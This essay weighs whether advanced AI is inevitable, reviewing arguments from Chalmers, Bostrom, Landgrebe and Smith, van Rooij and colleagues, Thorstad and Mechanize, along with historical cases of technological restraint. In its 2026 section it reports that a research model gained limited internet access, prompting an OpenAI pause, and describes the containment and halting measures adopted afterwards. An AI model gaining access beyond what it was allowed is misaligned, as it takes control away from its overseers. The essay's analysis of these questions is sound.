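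Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade spent on driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Putting such a model into a new job might then be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Waymo's expansion supports the claim about new cities, because it added later cities much faster than its first five. It is less clear that a new job is like a new city, and Karpathy replied that language models still make too many mistakes for him to accept the comparison fully.

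The experience with cars lowered Christiano's forecast for other AI, but not by much. In July 2023 he gave a 30 percent chance that within ten years AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. People who worked on self-driving cars had thought a similar forecast for their own field was too high, while the AI researchers he most respected thought his 30 percent was too low.

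## Must advanced AI come if it is possible, and could people prevent it?

Some people expect advanced AI because of the human brain rather than any trend. The brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so the laws of physics must allow such objects to exist. This is good evidence that advanced AI is possible in principle, and the slow progress of driverless cars doesn't weaken it. But in the year 1000 birds were equally good evidence that flying machines were possible, and nobody could build one. The existence of brains doesn't show whether people can find a workable design, could afford to build it or would choose to.

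### "Absent defeaters"

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the point about brains into an argument with three premises.

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts follow laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long, copying its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour approximately.
3. Such an emulation would be AI of at least human level.

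The philosopher Chalmers concluded that human-level AI will come "before long", meaning within centuries, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, and he named disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war could destroy the necessary industry, or people could decide that AI was a bad idea and ban the research. He deliberately did not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because that would have made his conclusion almost empty.

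The second premise is the least secure. Even if physics allows someone to simulate a brain, they would still have to measure one in enough detail and pay for the computing. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. By human-level he meant only the intelligence of an average person, which is a lower standard than advanced AI. But language models have acquired many human abilities without copying a brain, so emulation is not the only route.

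He added that nothing within AI research can rule out the defeaters. Evidence about them has to come from politics and history.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, made a more general claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The idea is that if people keep searching, they will eventually find whatever can be found.

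The chance that advanced AI ever arrives depends on how likely research is to produce it each year and how likely research is to end for good. Suppose research never ends and has a 1 percent chance of success each year. The chance that advanced AI arrives within t years is then 1 − 0.99^t, which is 63 percent after a century and more than 99.99 percent after a thousand years. If research instead has a yearly chance p of succeeding and a yearly chance q of ending for good, the chance that AI comes first is about p/(p + q). With p at 1 percent, that is 91 percent if q is 0.1 percent, but only 50 percent if q is also 1 percent.

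The yearly chance of success might also shrink as researchers use up the easy ideas. If it began at 1 percent and halved every 50 years, the total chance would never exceed about 51 percent, even if research went on forever. So Bostrom's conjecture holds only if the search continues and keeps a reasonable chance of success.

Fisher and Severini report that in 2009 Bostrom named two conditions for a future transformed by superintelligence: that current trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. He thought both likely but neither guaranteed. They contrast him with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 called the transformation inevitable while admitting that nobody could predict how it would happen.

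### Is human intelligence too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that advanced AI can never exist. They accept that the mind is physical, but they argue that computers can only run mathematical models and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system such as a person in a changing environment.

They base this on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. To show how the two can differ, they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 percent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round.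 After 100 rounds, players who started with $1 have about $130 on average, while the typical player has half a cent.

A machine-learning system's success on past examples reliably predicts its future success only if new situations come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that engineers could not have sampled, so no training set will ever be enough. They don't think brain emulation avoids the problem. An exact simulation would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, and would still reproduce only one possible history.

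That figure matters less than it seems to, because Chalmers asked only for approximately the same behaviour. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) makes a similar objection to the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first set out their case. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks they have shown at most that current mathematics can't model a brain perfectly. They would also have to rule out methods nobody has invented yet. And an AI doesn't need a perfect model. People often predict badly and misunderstand one another, and an AI would only have to perform within the human range.

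Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that complex systems make this unattainable. Rapaport answered that the cars only need to have fewer serious accidents than people do. Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers, although nobody has proved mathematically that they are safe.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail if people keep testing them on problems absent from their training data. This already looks wrong in mathematics. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, when a mathematician working with Claude released the one that the Lean community certified. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and ordinary life does not. Their prediction has held up better on METR's tasks that required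 judgement, where AI models did badly.

Landgrebe and Smith spend much of their new paper attacking benchmarks. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 programming benchmark problems that a strong model had often failed, and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some of the tests used to check solutions rejected correct ones, which would make a model look worse than it was. The audit also found signs that models had seen some answers in training, which would make them look better. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks do not prove advanced AI impossible.

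### A proof about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They argue that nobody could find one by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones from the future. Each data point pairs a situation, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would:

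Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in that situation. If there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show either of two, random guessing works 25 percent of the time. The program has to beat guessing by a small margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

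van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. Their proof that it is intractable works by contradiction.

1. They start from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A player can draw samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The player has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would also give fast solutions to thousands of famous problems for which nobody has found one.
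2. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Call it M.
3. Give M the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
4. Run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
5. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly have found one that beats a coin toss. If no short program can beat a coin toss, the best one will fail the test. Either way, the player learns the answer quickly.

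Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, M cannot exist, and the time needed for AI-by-Learning must grow faster than any fixed power of n. For instance, if a method takes 2ⁿ steps, every ten extra bits multiply the time by about 1,000.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out a mistake in the third step. M was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof gives it strings from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. M could fail on those distributions and still learn human behaviour well. Requiring M to learn from every such distribution would fix the proof, but it would then show only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

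Guerzhoy shows how serious this is by applying the proof to image labeling. If the data are labeled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, the same steps "prove" that no program can learn to label them, although programs learned to do so years ago. The steps would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely write random strings of letters. Learning methods work by starting with assumptions that suit the structure of their data. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no such assumptions could make it learnable in a reasonable time. Pointing to unlearnable behaviour, such as messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, wouldn't be enough. Other people can't predict those messages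 either, so an AI that failed to do so would be no less human-like.

Because the proof sets a low standard, its conclusion is also easy to compare with real systems. A language model typically chooses the next piece of text from tens of thousands of possibilities, so random guessing would almost never match what a person wrote. OpenAI's best published result implies that its model typically assigned each piece of code a probability of about 47 percent. van Rooij and colleagues answer that AI systems look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously, and that their errors must become enormous in complex situations. But the proof only shows how difficulty grows, so it doesn't establish how complex a situation must be before learning becomes impractical.

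Their argument about the word "inevitable" is stronger. They say that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must show that people have a practical way of finding it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

### Thorstad on runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that it would then rapidly improve itself far beyond that level, which is what I. J. Good and Chalmers expected. His argument therefore counts against an intelligence explosion but not against advanced AI.

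Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion requires implausible growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 paper in which the same kind of curve, fitted to world population, became infinite in 2026, when the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad expects growth in machine intelligence to slow for two main reasons. One is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and companies kept up the pace of improvement only by spending far more. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. The other reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program's running time is eliminated and the rest stays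 the same, the program runs only ten times faster.

These are good reasons to expect a slowdown eventually, but they don't show at what level of ability it would begin. Thorstad grants that falling research productivity may not be a great obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Advanced AI was far beyond what was known when he wrote in 2022, but it is much closer now.

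### Does competition leave anyone a choice?

None of these arguments shows that advanced AI is impossible. If it is possible, people might still decide not to build it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, deny that people have this choice. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which will reach the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way.

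As evidence, Barnett and colleagues first note that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also observe that Spain and the Aztec empire, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, money, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that most problems have only one efficient solution, which societies find once they have the means.

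They then consider apparent cases of restraint. They argue that nuclear power was easy to limit because countries could burn coal or gas instead, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute, so states built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. They accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but point out that it became feasible only about a generation ago and would take many decades to give any country an advantage. AI could bring large economic gains quickly, so they conclude that full automation is inevitable and that people can only hasten or delay it.

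Simultaneous invention shows that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention. If Hall had given up in 1885, Héroult would still have found the process for smelting aluminum. But it doesn't show what would happen if a single rule applied to everyone. Suppose ten laboratories could build advanced AI and each is 90 percent likely to hold back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Under a law that applies to all of them, the chance depends mostly on whether the law is passed and enforced.

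In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes Barnett and colleagues' use of the wheel as an example of an invention that separate civilisations arrived at. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built wide paved roads. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves.

Drago also thinks people steered the development of energy technology. Governments subsidised renewable power for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. If Wright's law is right, solar panels became cheap because people kept making them, which makes this a strong example.

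Drago's most serious charge is that the essay's thesis can't be tested. If people don't develop a technology, a determinist can say that its advantage wasn't decisive or that not enough time has passed. The same is true of Bostrom's conjecture. Barnett and colleagues could make their thesis testable by saying in advance how large an advantage counts as decisive and how long a society could forgo a technology that offers one.

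Other critics concentrate on what the essay leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argues that humanity could get better at acting together, which would make its past failures a poor guide. According to *Human agency at stake*, a forum post, another critic accepts determinism but thinks that accidents of history can still send societies down different paths. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a blogger who largely shares the essay's determinism objects that the essay hardly argues for its other claim, that the automated world will be good.

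Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, has a more careful account of how technology constrains people, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies are free to reject a useful technology, but they compete with others that may adopt it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that this competition eventually forces the rest to adopt it too or lose their resources to the group that did. He thinks competition between states over many decades leaves little room for choice, while a single company or government may have plenty of choice over a few years.

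On this account, competitive pressure depends on how large the advantage is and how soon it comes. Suppose two countries have equal economies, and the first grows by 3 percent a year. If AI lets the second grow by 10 percent a year, its economy will be 3.7 times as large as the first's after 20 years, and the first will have reason to worry. If AI adds only half a percentage point to the second's growth, the difference after 20 years will be about 10 percent, which the first could easily tolerate.

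Competition also drives adoption only if the advantage goes to whoever adopts the technology. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that AI may not be an ordinary arms race. If an uncontrollable AI would be as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else, a country gains nothing by building it first. Competition would then push countries towards advanced AI only as long as their governments believed they could control it.

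### Stopped, delayed or unprofitable?

In the same essay, Grace listed technologies that people have held back from despite their apparent value. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI, collected more in *Paths Untaken* (2022). Both think restraint is more common than people assume. This is plausible, because technologies that nobody pursued are less well known than those that changed the world. But a technology can also fail because it is unprofitable, so each case needs checking. The last two rows are useful comparisons for AI.

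| Technology | What happened | Stopped, delayed or unprofitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed birth, although Dolly the sheep was born in 1996 | Stopped so far, with little to gain |
| Nuclear power | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China builds more | Stopped in some countries, unprofitable in others |
| Supersonic airliners | Concorde retired in 2003 | Mostly unprofitable |
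| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them | Not stopped, but confined to a few states |
| Combining DNA from different species | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 | Delayed by months |

Human cloning is the best example of a technology that people stopped everywhere, at least for now. Dozens of countries ban it, but the bans have never faced much pressure, because cloning is risky and few parents want a clone. Dolly the sheep was the only success among 277 reconstructed eggs, and anyone who tried the same with people would risk many miscarriages and sick children. Gene editing had a stronger appeal. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite wide agreement that nobody should attempt it yet, and a court later sent him to prison.

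Austria is the clearest case of people rejecting a technology that was ready to use. In 1978, its voters decided by 50.5 to 49.5 percent not to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Germany also closed its nuclear plants by political choice. Both countries had other sources of electricity, as Barnett and colleagues would point out, and neither choice stopped nuclear power elsewhere. In the United States, the main obstacle was cost, but part of that cost came from safety rules that voters wanted, so the failure was not purely commercial.

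Supersonic airliners are weak evidence that people can hold back a technology. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's version in 1971, two years before the American ban on supersonic flights over land. Concorde was allowed to cross the Atlantic, yet only two airlines bought it. In 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban. If supersonic airliners return, the ban will have helped delay them by several decades.

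Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control technology. The great powers built them and have kept them. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Many other countries could have built their own and chose not to, often because an ally promised to protect them. So governments can confine even a decisive technology to a few states for decades. This offers limited comfort to people who want nobody to build advanced AI, since a single developer might be enough to bring about what they fear.

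No case in the table has all the features that make AI hard to stop. AI already earns its developers a lot of money, its benefits come quickly, and people can copy the finished software. But training the largest models takes huge data centres, which few companies can afford and which are much harder to hide than a cloning laboratory.

### What people tried in 2026

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI now uses its strongest models to search continually for weaknesses in the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios,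 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026).

The pause in DNA research is a close parallel to OpenAI's September pause. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and the following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of them under containment rules. Like OpenAI, they wanted to continue safely. OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days and applied only to that company, which released 377 mathematical results the following month. The pause proves that a leading developer can stop training when it wants to, but it is little evidence about whether several rivals would stop for years.

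Public Citizen and other nonprofits are seeking a much longer halt. On November 12, 2026, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A victory would put five competitors under the same rule, so none would have to trust the others to hold back, but it would not bind developers in China. A worldwide halt and the AI Futures Project's proposed delay until 2040 would both need an agreement between governments.

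### When belief in inevitability matters

Developers and governments have less reason to hold back if they expect everyone else to go ahead. Suppose that, for each of two developers, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, while holding back is worth 10 if the other also holds back and 0 if it doesn't. Each then does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. If someone convinces each developer that the other is certain to race, both will race, although each would have preferred that neither did.

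Belief matters much less if racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. If racing while the other holds back were worth 12 instead of 6, each developer would do better to race even if it trusted the other completely. Only an outside rule with penalties could then change the result. Nobody knows which numbers fit AI better, and they may differ between companies and governments.

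Drago suspects that Mechanize has a practical reason to call automation inevitable, since its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. He compares the company to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. Barnett and colleagues claim only that automation will come eventually, and they want it sooner, so recruiting engineers doesn't quite contradict their view. But if a few more engineers can speed up automation, engineers can also delay it by refusing to do the work.
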